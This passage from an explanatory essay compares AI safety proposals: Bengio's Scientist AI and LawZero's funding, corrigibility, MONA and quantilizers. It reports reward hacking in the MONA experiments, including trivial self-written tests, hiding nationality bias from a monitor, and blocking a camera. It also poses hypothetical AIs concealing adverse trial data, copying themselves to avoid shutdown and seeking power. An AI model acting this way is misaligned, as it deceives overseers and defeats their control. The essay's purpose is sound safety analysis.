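The 2026 design leaves this choice to ordinary program code instead of the Predictor. The Predictor answers only hypothetical questions, such as "What would the chance be if the system announced 5%?" The code then selects one of the consistent answers by a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm. If no answer is consistent, it can select the one that comes closest. The system still influences the customers, but in a direction that people chose openly.

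For this to work, the Predictor has to predict accurately what would follow from announcements nobody has made. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, ensuring that accuracy is still an open problem. The 2025 paper had suggested asking about a world in which the answer has no influence, as Armstrong's counterfactual oracle does. That avoids the choice between 5% and 90%, but the forecast is for a different world from the one in which people read it.

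### Knowledge that never reaches the answer

A network might also contain knowledge that doesn't appear in its output. AI safety researchers call the problem of extracting it *eliciting latent knowledge*. A chess master may sense that a position is lost without being able to explain why, and a neural network could likewise hold a great deal of knowledge that it can't explain.

Bengio and colleagues say their design solves only part of this problem. The Predictor can answer questions about anything people can put into words, including things nobody has observed, but it can't be relied on to reveal knowledge that has no verbal form. Bengio argued in his talk that safety doesn't require it to. He expects that, with enough data and computing power, the Predictor may leave out something it could have deduced but will not confidently assert a falsehood. People can then treat "I don't know" as a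 reason not to act.

Most questions about harm don't have a definite answer in advance, so he converts them into questions that do. For example, nobody can be certain whether a patient will suffer liver damage, but the statement "The posterior probability of liver damage is between 1% and 2%" is either true or false once the data and the initial beliefs are fixed. A guardrail could then be set to allow the treatment only if the Predictor assigns high confidence to the probability being below some limit. The guarantee applies in the long run, so a Predictor with limited training could still assign high confidence to a false statement.

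When an audience member asked which part of the programme was most likely to be difficult, Bengio said that the hidden statements might drift from their ordinary meaning. He had arguments against this but couldn't completely rule it out. For example, "This medicine is safe" might come to mean "Regulators would approve this medicine". The two statements agree in almost every case, so the difference would rarely show up in the data. They differ when a medicine has a danger that regulators would miss.

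The 2026 paper's answer is that the same words also appear in translations, paraphrases, contradictions and measurements, and a shifted meaning would fit all of these less well. That should catch large shifts, but it is less likely to catch small ones that matter only in rare cases. Bengio proposed testing whether the Predictor's statements mean what an ordinary language model would take them to mean, which would help where the ordinary model understands the subject.

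### What the argument takes for granted

The theorem is a proof, but much of what surrounds it is not. The main assumptions are these.

- **Sorting the data.** Bengio and colleagues state what contextualisation must achieve but give no complete algorithm for it. Someone also has to decide what counts as fact. They give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified one, though nobody reads that off an instrument. An attacker who fooled the sorting process could plant falsehoods among the facts.
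- **Neutral starting points.** Nobody has chosen the data or the initial beliefs so as to push the posterior toward harm.
- **Language.** The hidden statements keep their ordinary meaning, even on subjects where the data contain only claims.
- **Closeness to the posterior.** The trained Predictor gets close to the posterior on the questions people will ask. The paper doesn't calculate how close a given amount of computing power would bring it.
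- **Knowledge of hazards.** The data contain enough information to recognise the danger. An honest Predictor could still approve a new kind of poison because nothing in its data resembled it.
- **Small risks that add up.** The guardrail checks one answer at a time. If each of 1,000 answers raised the odds of a harm by 1%, together they would multiply the odds by 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. The designers would need a way to limit the total.
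- **The two factors.** Nobody can directly compute R_shell or C_bad for a real system.

Bengio and colleagues also leave to future work the exact relationship between the plain rule against rewarding consequences and its mathematical version. They do argue that a training score that rewards preferred outcomes would break the symmetry. LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The result doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that people build on top of the Predictor.

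### Experiments still to come

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. The closest evidence in the 2025 paper comes from related methods that have learned to generate cause-and-effect theories and sample them roughly in proportion to their probability given the data. Those theories were short and narrow in subject, and Bengio and colleagues said the methods had yet to be shown to scale up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls Scientist AI the most holistic framework of its kind that its authors know of, but notes that most such approaches differ significantly from how leading models are normally trained. The success of those models is therefore only indirect evidence that Scientist AI would work.

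LawZero is testing the components one at a time, at increasing scale. In July 2026, it announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components (LawZero, 2026).

Some of the proposed tests are straightforward. Researchers could ask the Predictor whether a claim is true and whether a particular person would say it, then check whether it distinguishes the two questions in subjects where it has seen only claims. They could reword or translate a question and check whether the probability stays the same. They could test R_shell by searching for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none wouldn't confirm it, because a search can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible networks.

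Researchers could also retrain an existing language model on contextualised data, which would take much less compute than training from scratch. The paper accepts this as a way to gather evidence about honesty and accuracy, but rules it out for the Predictor, which has to start from a random network so that it doesn't inherit the habits a language model picks up by imitating people.

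## Does a goal-free predictor stay safe once it is put to work?

Suppose LawZero's experiments go well, and it has a Predictor that gives honest probabilities and has no aims of its own. The medicine company asks about three things it could do next and gets these invented answers:

| Action | Chance of approval | Chance of serious harm to patients |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the trial as planned | 35% | 1% |
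| Open a second trial site | 60% | 1% |
| Leave out the patients with bad reactions | 80% | 10% |

A programmer at the company then writes a few lines of code that get the Predictor's estimate of the chance of approval after each action, pick the action with the highest chance, and carry it out. The code leaves out the patients with bad reactions. Every probability was correct, and the Predictor favoured none of the results. But the whole system performs outcome search, because the programmer chose approval as the goal, the Predictor forecasts the results, and the code selects and carries out the action. In Karnofsky's terms, the code has turned a tool into an agent.

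### Agency in plain sight

In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues answer a related objection, that a competitive AI has to be an agent because it must run experiments, look things up and adapt as it goes. They don't deny that the whole system may need to act, but they would have people, or a scaffold whose code people have inspected, choose the actions, while the Predictor only gives probabilities.

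They allow the scaffold to use a tool, such as a medical database, only to make the answer to the current question more accurate. Any document the scaffold finds must go through contextualisation before it reaches the Predictor. If developers train a component to choose which searches to run, they may reward it for helping the Predictor fit its data, but not for its effects on the world.

The advantage is that someone can check what the system is aiming for. An auditor who read the programmer's code would see that it counts approval and ignores harm. A goal that a network learned through reinforcement learning is much harder to find. But a goal can be easy to read and still be dangerous, like Russell's instruction to cure cancer as quickly as possible. An auditor can also know the rule for choosing without knowing which of thousands of options the system will choose.

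The paper's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it concerns Predictors that understate harm, and this one would have put the harm at 10% if the code had queried it. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents built on the Predictor to future work, along with what happens when several Predictors interact.

### From oracle to agent

Bengio at first presented the Predictor mainly as a safe oracle. In April 2026 he told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he could have explained the plan better. He said that people are demanding and building agents, so his programme has a second stage, an agentic Scientist AI that uses the Predictor to choose its actions. Wiblin recalled that critics had once complained how easily someone could turn an oracle into an agent, which Bengio now proposed to do deliberately while keeping the safety guarantees.

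The agent would judge each possible action by

P(the user's goal and a safety goal are both met | the action)

Suppose the medicine company's safety goal is to avoid serious harm to patients, and that approval and harm are independent. Opening the second site scores 0.60 × 0.99 ≈ 0.59. Leaving out the bad reactions scores 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, so the agent would still leave them out. Including safety in the score isn't enough when a plan's higher chance of success outweighs its added risk.

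Bengio's design also includes a guardrail with a separate limit on harm. With a limit of 2%, the guardrail rejects concealment no matter how likely it is to succeed, and the agent opens the second site. A broader safety goal that included not deceiving the regulator would also work, because concealment would then score close to zero. Either way, people have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept, which Bengio regards as a choice for society.

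He doesn't think anyone has to define harm with a formula. The Predictor works in ordinary language, and when a phrase has several meanings, its answer should reflect all of them. Suppose a plan drops three patients who missed appointments, and there is an equally good case for and against calling this deception of the regulator. The Predictor would put the chance of deception near 50%, and the guardrail would block the plan. This is safe, but an agent that refused every plan with a debatable step would get few medicines approved.

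### Exploiting the guardrail's mistakes

Three actions are easy to compare, but a hard project has too many possible actions to list, so the agent needs a learned planner to propose promising ones. The guardrail is a neural network and will always make some mistakes. If the search is wide enough, it will miss some harmful actions, just as a human reviewing an advice-only AI's plans would. If developers trained the planner separately by reinforcement learning, it might learn from past rejections which harmful actions the guardrail wrongly scores as safe. Bengio calls this over-optimisation, and he considers it hopeless to rely on any guardrail against a fully adversarial planner.

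His first remedy is to have the system estimate how reliable each of its answers is. Suppose the guardrail estimates the risk of two actions at 1% each, under a limit of 2%. For one action the plausible range is 0.5% to 1.5%, so the guardrail allows it. For the other it is 0.1% to 9%, so the guardrail blocks it. If a planner searched for strange cases, the guardrail would often block its actions for this second reason.

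He would also train the planner and the guardrail together, as one network that selects actions and estimates how likely an action is to cause harm. Since the developers control both parts, they can avoid pushing the planner toward actions whose risks the guardrail can't estimate confidently.

These remedies work on mistakes the network is unsure about, but much less well on confident ones. Using the same network for the proposal and the check may even make confident mistakes harder to catch, because both would miss any hazard the network never learned about. Even a planner that isn't hostile will tend to pick actions whose risks it has underestimated, because it chooses the best-looking of many.

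Bengio told Wiblin that the mathematics behind the Predictor's guarantee would also apply to the agent. He said the agent would be extremely unlikely to achieve any harmful goal that an untrained network could reach only by incredible luck. The paper that followed in July proves this kind of result only for the Predictor.

### Planning without reinforcement learning

Bengio once showed a meeting of reinforcement learning researchers a slide that read only "Reinforcement learning is evil." He thinks that rewarding a system for what it achieves in the world leads to instrumental goals and reward hacking, which give it goals its developers never chose. In his view this applies even to rewards for accurate forecasts. An oracle rewarded for accuracy over many years could gain by lying now if the lie got it more computing power or made the world easier to predict, for example by leaving no people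 in it.

His agent would learn from records instead. These could include what people or other agents did, what they observed and what happened next, and the Predictor would learn from them what tends to follow an action. Wiblin worried that such a system might know a great deal and still be unable to navigate a web page, as had been true of knowledgeable models a year or two earlier. Bengio answered that it could learn to do this from records of agents using web pages.

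This would remove one source of unwanted goals, but Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on how an AI learned to plan. Suppose someone might switch off the agent before the medicine is approved. An honest Predictor could report that approval is more likely if the agent first copies itself to another computer, and a scaffold that ranked actions only by the chance of approval would select that one. So the safety goal still has to rule out dangerous steps toward a goal that people chose.

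The same problem arises when the agent chooses experiments. Branwen argued that agents learn faster because they can do this, and Bengio replies that a good predictor can also estimate how much an experiment would teach:

information gain = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the result

In the earlier example, two theories say that a medicine damages the livers of either 1% or 21% of patients. If they are equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit. A test on liver cells that points to the right theory 90% of the time, whichever is true, would leave about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, a gain of 0.53. Giving very high doses to healthy volunteers might settle the question and gain the whole bit. An agent that pursued information alone would choose to dose the volunteers. Bengio would apply a safety goal here too, so the agent would test the cells and learn more slowly.

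### Would it cost more or do less?

Bengio expects training to cost about as much as it does for current models, because the design uses the same kinds of network and the same raw text. But a competitive agent would need about as much computing power as the leading models, which LawZero can't afford. He thinks training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions of dollars, which would have to come from companies, governments or philanthropists.

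Bengio also expects the design to be more capable than current models of the same size, because it reasons explicitly step by step and because he thinks a model that understands causes will cope better when circumstances change. Wiblin was sceptical, since companies would presumably invest in a method that made better models. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept companies focused on small improvements to their existing models. That may explain their lack of interest, but it isn't evidence that the method works better.

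LawZero plans to test this in two ways. It would train small models of under about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It would also retrain larger existing models and track their honesty and ability during retraining. In early work, most of the openly available models that LawZero tried scored lower on standard tests after a little retraining on any data. Bengio suspects that these models had been fitted too closely to the tests. A drop in scores might therefore be weak evidence that honesty reduces ability.

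### A filter for other companies' agents

The first use of the Predictor would be simpler, as a filter on another company's agent. When the agent proposes an action, the Predictor estimates the chance that it will cause certain kinds of harm, and ordinary code blocks the action if the chance is too high. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. The system then installs the patch, asks for further checks or a person's approval, or falls back on a safer option. The article presents the filter as one of several protections, alongside limited permissions and independent monitoring.

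Companies already monitor their agents with either a small network or a full-size language model, but Bengio sees problems with both. A cleverer agent may easily fool a small network. A full-size language model may have hidden aims of its own, so the agent could corrupt it as prisoners can corrupt a guard. Bengio accepts that adding an equally capable Predictor would roughly double the cost of training, though he thinks a filter that specialises in harm would need less computing power.

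The filter would be in a weaker position than the guardrail inside Bengio's own agent. It would watch an agent that another company trained, so LawZero could not keep that agent away from the filter's mistakes. The first version of the filter may also be an existing model that LawZero has retrained, which the theorem would not cover. Bengio accepts these weaknesses because he thinks an imperfect filter would reduce the risk and allow time to build something better.

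An earlier theorem by Bengio and collaborators concerns filters more directly. It assumes that the filter relies on the most cautious of the plausible theories, so for the liver medicine it would use a risk of 21%, not the average of 11%. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical essay on the proposal, points out that the proof works only if the true theory is among those the filter considers. If the real risk were 40% and no theory allowed for that, the proof would set no limit on the harm. Ruling this out would require checking that the filter's model of the world is adequate, which is much of the original problem.

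False alarms could also frustrate the people who use a filter. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the filter blocks 99% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, it blocks 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. About 99% of its alarms are false, so a company in a hurry would be tempted to raise the limit.

### Who keeps the limits in place?

The same critical essay objects more broadly that the case for a Predictor without goals holds only while nobody adds a scaffold that gives it goals, and that no theorem about training can prevent someone from adding one. The essay calls the absence of such a scaffold "a governance commitment, not a property of the artifact."

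Bengio agrees that technical safety is not enough, because someone could remove the guardrail or tell the AI to fend for itself. He wants countries to agree to build advanced AI safely, share its benefits, and not use it to dominate one another. He now sees a technical way to avoid losing control of AI by accident, so he thinks the likelier disaster is a small group using AI to seize power. The governance objection is therefore strong against any claim that the Predictor alone would make the world safe. It is weaker support for the claim that AI's usefulness can't be separated from its danger, because a safeguard that people can remove still works while it is in place.

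*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a problem that could arise even with careful users. Someone asks how to cure cancer, and the answer includes building an agent to do it. This is Armstrong's worry about tools. An honest predictor could still give this answer, because building the agent might be the best way to cure cancer. The guardrail could help, since it is meant to estimate the harm from releasing an answer, including harm from what people would do with it, but here it would have to predict the behaviour of an agent that doesn't exist yet.

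The essay also predicts that a system that can't explore will always lag behind the systems of laboratories that let their AI explore. Its theoretical reason is that correlations alone can't show what causes what, so an AI has to act to understand the world. This goes too far, because a system can learn about causes from records of experiments that people ran. A student can learn that a medicine works by reading about a trial in which doctors assigned it at random. But the records may not contain the experiment that a new question needs, and then someone has to run it. The practical point about falling behind is stronger, and Bengio's answer to it is the agent that chooses experiments.

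That answer may come too late. Bengio told Wiblin that the agentic version might take "more years than months". Wiblin doubted that the leading companies would have attention to spare even for good experimental results. LawZero therefore plans to have something usable at every stage, starting with the filter, and to seek stronger guarantees if there is time.

### LawZero's money and timetable

LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation two months after its launch. By the April 2026 interview, it had raised about US$35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with governments. Canada and Germany had already named its work as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

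In September the two governments committed much more, up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will pay for an office in Berlin and for computing in Canada through the data centre companies Hypertec and 5C. The leading companies together spend hundreds of billions, but Bengio had said that hundreds of millions would be enough for a proof of concept, which he hoped would persuade others to fund a full-scale model.

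LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant. In December 2026, LawZero's website described Scientist AI as "eliminating the risks caused by misalignment". That claim goes further than the July paper, which argues only that the risk from the Predictor itself is small under certain assumptions.

### Does building an agent concede the argument?

In his second stage, Bengio accepts much of the usefulness premise. He grants that people want agents, and he answers the worry about falling behind with a system that chooses its own experiments. He still denies that an AI becomes intelligent by pursuing outcomes. On his account, the Predictor supplies the understanding and the search comes afterwards, much as in Barak's picture of a forklift and its driver. The filter would also be useful even if LawZero built no agent itself.

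He still denies inseparability, but he now has to defend that denial differently. A Predictor that only answers questions leaves decisions to people, whereas the agent makes them itself. Its safety therefore depends on a well-chosen safety goal, a limit on risk, and estimates of harm that stay accurate while a planner searches for the best-looking action. If all of these worked at a competitive price, the inseparability premise would be false. But caution could also make the agent useless. Suppose a guardrail strict enough to stop concealment also refused 95 of every 100 original plans that would have succeeded harmlessly. The agent would be safe, but it would have lost most of its usefulness.

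## Can an AI plan well and still accept limits?

A guardrail has fewer plans to block if the planner seldom produces harmful ones. Several researchers have therefore looked for ways to build an agent that pursues results without using every available means. They accept that people want agents, but deny that an agent has to be ruthless to plan well.

### Caring about how, as well as what

Byrnes sketched an AI that plans well and still accepts limits in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, though he thinks an AI that searches for actions by their outcomes is ruthless by default. A *corrigible* AI lets people switch it off or change its goals. It also repairs its off switch if the switch breaks, and it never presses the switch itself or persuades anyone to press it.

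Byrnes doubts that an AI can be corrigible if it cares only about how the world ends up. He contrasts such preferences with preferences about what happens along the way, using Yudkowsky's example of a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then a cent to swap back, and so on. If the customer cares only about which pizza he gets, he is wasting money. Yudkowsky uses cases like this to argue that capable agents will have consistent preferences. But if the customer enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen, he is getting what he wants at a low price.

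Byrnes's agent would rate each plan on two criteria and choose one that does well on both. If its job were to make paperclips, the criteria would be how well the plan fits "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". The second criterion has to cover the whole course of the plan, because an AI that only wanted humans to end up in control could seize power now and give it back later.

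Some invented figures show what the second rating does for the medicine company. Suppose the AI scores each plan by

score = chance of approval + w × honesty rating

where w is the weight on honesty.

| Plan | Chance of approval | Honesty rating | Score if w = 0.5 | Score if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report all the bad reactions clearly | 60% | 1.0 | 1.10 | 2.60 |
| Leave them out | 80% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
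| Bury them in a long appendix | 78% | 0.9 | 1.23 | 2.58 |

With a weight of 0.5, the AI now includes the reactions but puts them where the regulator may not look. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour, because the search moves to the closest plan that the rule doesn't block. A weight of 2 fixes the problem, but the AI would then also reject a harmless plan with a 69% chance of approval if simplified wording lowered its honesty rating to 0.95, because that plan would score 2.59.

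A commenter on Byrnes's essay asked whether an AI that gave such concerns enough weight to be safe would still be useful. Carlsmith also thinks the weight has to be balanced, since absolute prohibitions would probably make an AI too cautious. He suggests that rules of conduct could work more like a filter. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action. A filter set at 0.95 would reject the appendix plan and keep the harmless one, but only because the ratings are right. A strong search would still find plans that the filter overrates.

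Byrnes expects his agent to keep most of the usefulness of outcome search, including the ability to invent things, debug its own code and carry out long plans. People also care about more than results, and they invented rocket engines. He accepts that an AI that cared only about paperclips would make more of them, but he considers this a fact about competition that people have to deal with, not a flaw in the design.

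### Would the limits survive greater ability?

A more capable AI might be able to rewrite itself. Byrnes argues that it wouldn't deliberately remove its concern for human control, because a plan to do so would rate terribly on human control. He acknowledges that this wouldn't protect against accidental changes.

Yudkowsky has called corrigibility "anti-natural", meaning that it goes against how powerful planning tends to work. Soares likewise expects a capable AI to treat correction as one more obstacle. Byrnes replies that they seem to picture an AI that cares only about the distant future, and haven't considered one that is slightly less powerful because it also cares about other things. Commenters disputed this account of Yudkowsky's and Soares's views, pointing out that earlier work at MIRI had defined goals over whole sequences of events.

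The off switch shows why it is hard to get an AI's preferences right. Suppose an AI's first choice is that nobody presses the switch, its second is that someone presses it and the AI turns off, and its last is that someone presses it and the AI stays on. The AI would prefer to turn off once someone pressed the switch, but it would also have a reason to stop people from pressing it. If its first two choices were swapped, it would have a reason to make someone press it. As one commenter explained, people want pressing the switch to *cause* the shutdown, and a preference for the two events to occur together doesn't capture that.

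Another commenter asked Byrnes to define "the humans will remain in control" mathematically in a toy world, because MIRI's researchers had studied similar ideas in more detail and found none that held up. Byrnes answered that nobody knows how to write such a definition. He thinks an AI could still learn the concept, since people use equally fuzzy ones such as "going to the football game". He had meant to rebut the claim that this line of research is doomed, not to offer a finished plan, and he said he had since become somewhat more sceptical of the research.

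Barnett and Gillen argue that hard tasks require an AI to pursue outcomes, and they worry that a constraint may remain separate from the reasoning it restricts. Such a constraint might resemble the urge to breathe in while you hold your breath, which limits what you do even though you don't endorse it and would gladly get around it. A critic of their paper replied that an AI's goals and constraints need not be fixed, because they could refer to concepts that the AI refines as it learns, partly from people's feedback. The medicine AI might start by thinking that honesty means making no false statements, then learn that people can also be deceived by a buried appendix. Its understanding of the limit would then improve along with its ability to find ways around the limit.

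This is a good answer to the worry that any limit learned early will soon be out of date. But the concept could also drift. Carlsmith notes that an AI's idea of lying might no longer fit once the AI understands the world in very different terms. Letting the AI repair its own idea of corrigibility is risky too, because the AI would have to think hard about how that idea could fail, and might lose the idea in the process. Nobody has shown that a concept refined by an AI far more capable than people would stay close to what people meant.

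### Rewarding steps instead of results

Developers could also change what training rewards. Suppose the medicine AI defines "serious reaction" in January and reports in December how many there have been. A narrow definition makes the December report look better. If training rewards the AI for that report and passes some of the reward back to what it did in January, the AI learns to write narrow definitions, even if nobody notices the connection.

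In *process supervision*, developers score each step of the work as well as the final result. This doesn't remove the problem by itself. If later rewards still count toward earlier steps, the AI learns to write a definition that looks reasonable *and* improves the December report. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed cutting that connection. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the difference from ordinary reinforcement learning is in what each action gets credit for:

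ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps

MONA: reward for this step + approval for this step

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing the step's results. The AI can therefore learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. Greenblatt's imagined project, in which a reviewer rates each hour of work, uses the same idea.

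Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried MONA in three small test environments. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model was asked for a sorting program and wrote the same test ten times. The test used a list that was already in order, so the model's code could return it unchanged. The MONA model's code did sort the list. That model earned less reward in training than the ordinary model but did better on separate tests that neither model had written. The researchers had told both models at the start to act as bad programmers, because Gemini was already too good at these problems to improve much. The experiment is therefore better evidence about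 which habits training reinforces than about whether MONA can teach new skills.

In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject the loan. The researchers had rigged the data. The right decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while the applicants' finances pointed to the right decision only 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one earned −1, so the highest average reward without using nationality was

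0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

Ordinary training produced a model that scored above 0.4. It described English applicants in a more doubtful tone, then based its decision on that tone. A monitor that searched for mentions of nationality flagged almost nothing, but the model's performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

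The third environment was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into the hole, but the game ended once the camera detected a box going in. Agents that planned many moves ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as its designers intended.

### What MONA gives up

The loan model gave up all the reward it could have earned above 0.4, which is what its designers wanted. On other tasks, the lost reward could come from good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts but proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because nobody would have approved it beforehand.

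A MONA agent can do more than copy people. The paper proves that if the approval for each step correctly reflects how well an expert would do from there, a fully trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. It can consider more possible steps than the expert would and choose the best. MONA should therefore keep much of an AI's usefulness on jobs where people can recognise a good step even if they wouldn't have thought of it. The AI would lose much more of its usefulness on a project such as curing cancer at thirty times the present speed, where people might not understand why a step helps or have time to judge it.

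Overseers will be tempted to look at results. In one version of the loan test, a summary's approval depended on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The model soon learned to influence the copy by hinting at nationality, and the cheating returned.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. A model could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer, or flatter the overseer into approving a bad plan. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough to check, but a superhuman AI might do serious damage in a single small step. An agent trained with MONA might also still pursue longer schemes if it picked up a tendency toward them elsewhere in its training. The language models in the MONA experiments took only two steps, so nobody knows how well the method works on projects with hundreds of steps. In his review of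 *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Byrnes called this general approach sound in principle but was sceptical about the practicalities.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. They think people can still catch and correct most reward hacking, so MONA isn't yet worth the lost performance. They want developers to understand the method before they need it.

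### A good plan instead of the best one

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer* as an alternative to an AI that always takes the top-scoring plan. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes how it works. It starts with a collection of ordinary actions, each weighted by how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks them by expected result, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random according to the weights.

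Keeping only the top fraction q makes each of the remaining actions 1/q times as likely as before. No action can gain more than that, so

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from ordinary actions

Suppose one in 100,000 of the plans that people would ordinarily propose is disastrous. If an AI picks at random from the top 1% of those plans, its chance of choosing a disastrous one is at most 100 times higher, or one in 1,000. This holds even if every disastrous plan is in the top 1%, and nobody has to know which plans they are. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says the main attraction is that people can trust a class of actions without trusting any single action in it.

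The table shows what happens as q changes, assuming that the quality of ordinary plans follows a bell curve. Quality is in standard deviations above the average plan.

| q | Highest possible risk of disaster | Average quality of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (copies people) | 1 in 100,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 3.4 |
| 0.001% | no limit | 4.5 |

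Each tenfold cut in q multiplies the possible risk by ten but improves the plan by less than the previous cut did. A quantilizer can therefore get much of the benefit of searching at modest risk, as long as some ordinary plans are good.

Quantilizers may not be both safe and useful for the hardest tasks. Suppose only one in a billion of the plans that people might propose would cure cancer. To have a good chance of picking one that works, a quantilizer would have to choose from around the top billionth of plans, and the limit on risk would then be meaningless. Quantilizers therefore help least with the tasks that best support the usefulness premise.

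Long projects are also a problem for quantilizers. Suppose q is 1% at every decision, and a disaster would take 50 coordinated decisions. Each decision could become 100 times as likely, so the whole sequence could become 100^50, or 10^100, times as likely. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they face the same kind of choice repeatedly. Choosing one complete plan at the start would avoid multiplying the risk at each decision, but the plan would have to allow for every surprise in advance.

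Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee also assumes ordinary actions have no unlimited benefits that the score leaves out. Otherwise, hidden benefits could cancel out hidden harms in the average over ordinary actions, and a quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the helpful ones. If both hidden benefits and hidden harms could be unlimited, only copying people comes with a guarantee.

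Carey also tested quantilizers on a car stuck between two hills, a one-legged robot and a pinball game, giving them a flawed score to pursue in each. They did better by the true measure than agents that maximised the flawed score. But they clearly beat simple imitation only with the robot, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The guarantee against disaster applied only in the pinball game, so a quantilizer can have that guarantee and still gain little or nothing over copying people.

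Developers already use a rough substitute for quantilizers. *explained simply quantilizers* describes generating N candidate actions and taking the best, which is almost as good as a quantilizer and simpler to build. No action becomes more than N times as likely as it was before. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried this method on models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. In one test with 75 candidates, always taking the highest-scoring action led to safety violations in 7.8% of attempts. Favouring high scores without always taking the highest cut this to 5.2%. It also raised the share of tasks completed safely from 48.7% to 53.0%, because the system had often overrated the top-scoring action. The gains were smaller in another test, and no single setting was best in every case.

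So a less intense search can sometimes improve both safety and performance. But this evidence comes from short robot tasks, and the softer rule isn't a true quantilizer. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a contributor who had proposed making AIs risk-averse said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### Could training give an AI a character that holds?

Companies mostly limit today's models in a less mathematical way, by training them to be helpful and honest and to refuse harmful requests. In a 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that such training might work better than pessimists expect. He wrote that they had mistaken a loose argument about incentives for a proof. Their argument assumed that an AI would pursue a single narrow goal, but Anthropic's researchers had found models to be psychologically far more complex. He still considered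 power-seeking a real risk, though not inevitable.

Readers of the essay argued about how capable AIs will think, and one described two programming agents. The first looks for the actions most likely to get the software written, and finds that taking over the world is one of them. The second has learned to do the kinds of things that produce good code. It can follow the argument for taking over the world, and even find it logical, but it isn't motivated by it, just as most people wouldn't be. On this view, an AI will care about power only if its training leads it to.

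The same reader pointed out that people think in both ways. Nobody could have reached the Moon without reasoning from consequences. But research on expertise suggests that experts in established fields often see the right move at once, and that it is typically novices who work everything out from its consequences.

A critic answered that the value of power is a fact about the world, visible in markets and computer security, and doesn't depend on how any particular AI thinks. The behaviour of current models gave him little comfort because he thought they were not powerful enough to be a test. He argued that an AI with no tendency to seek power would be too weak to do what people want from it. Even if someone built a powerful AI that was restrained, he added, someone else could build a stronger one without the restraint.

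The critic is right that power helps with many goals, but that doesn't determine which plans a trained AI will consider or choose. In his last point, which is the competitive version of the inseparability premise, he grants that a restrained and useful AI may be possible. The comparison with experts also has a weakness. Experts can rely on trained habits because their problems resemble earlier ones, but the case for outcome search is strongest when problems are unfamiliar. An AI with a shaped character could therefore keep nearly all of its usefulness in ordinary programming. In new science, it would have to search for what works, and its character would have to stay intact during the search.

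Carlsmith describes how an AI might plan well and still accept limits. It could pursue a distant result because its instructions call for it, without caring about the result for its own sake. It would pursue profit for a company as a conscientious employee does, and stop when told to. Such an AI wouldn't need perfectly human values. If it had learned a slightly odd idea of honesty that agrees with ours in nearly every real situation, it would still recognise and reject most lies, much as an image classifier can recognise cats reliably without seeing them as people do. Small errors matter more when an AI tries to produce as much of something as possible. A system that recognises cats well might still produce something strange if it searched for the most catlike image possible.

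Carlsmith finds it encouraging that current models often behave well in situations unlike their training. Yudkowsky doubts this will last because training corrects beliefs and goals differently. Training penalises the wrong predictions that a false belief leads to, but it never penalises a bad goal that produces good behaviour throughout training.

Carlsmith is mainly hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which people could still partly contain. He thinks it is "extremely dangerous" to rely on AIs smarter than people to turn down chances to take power, and if people have to do it, he wants them to move quickly to a safer arrangement.

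## What do today's AI systems show?

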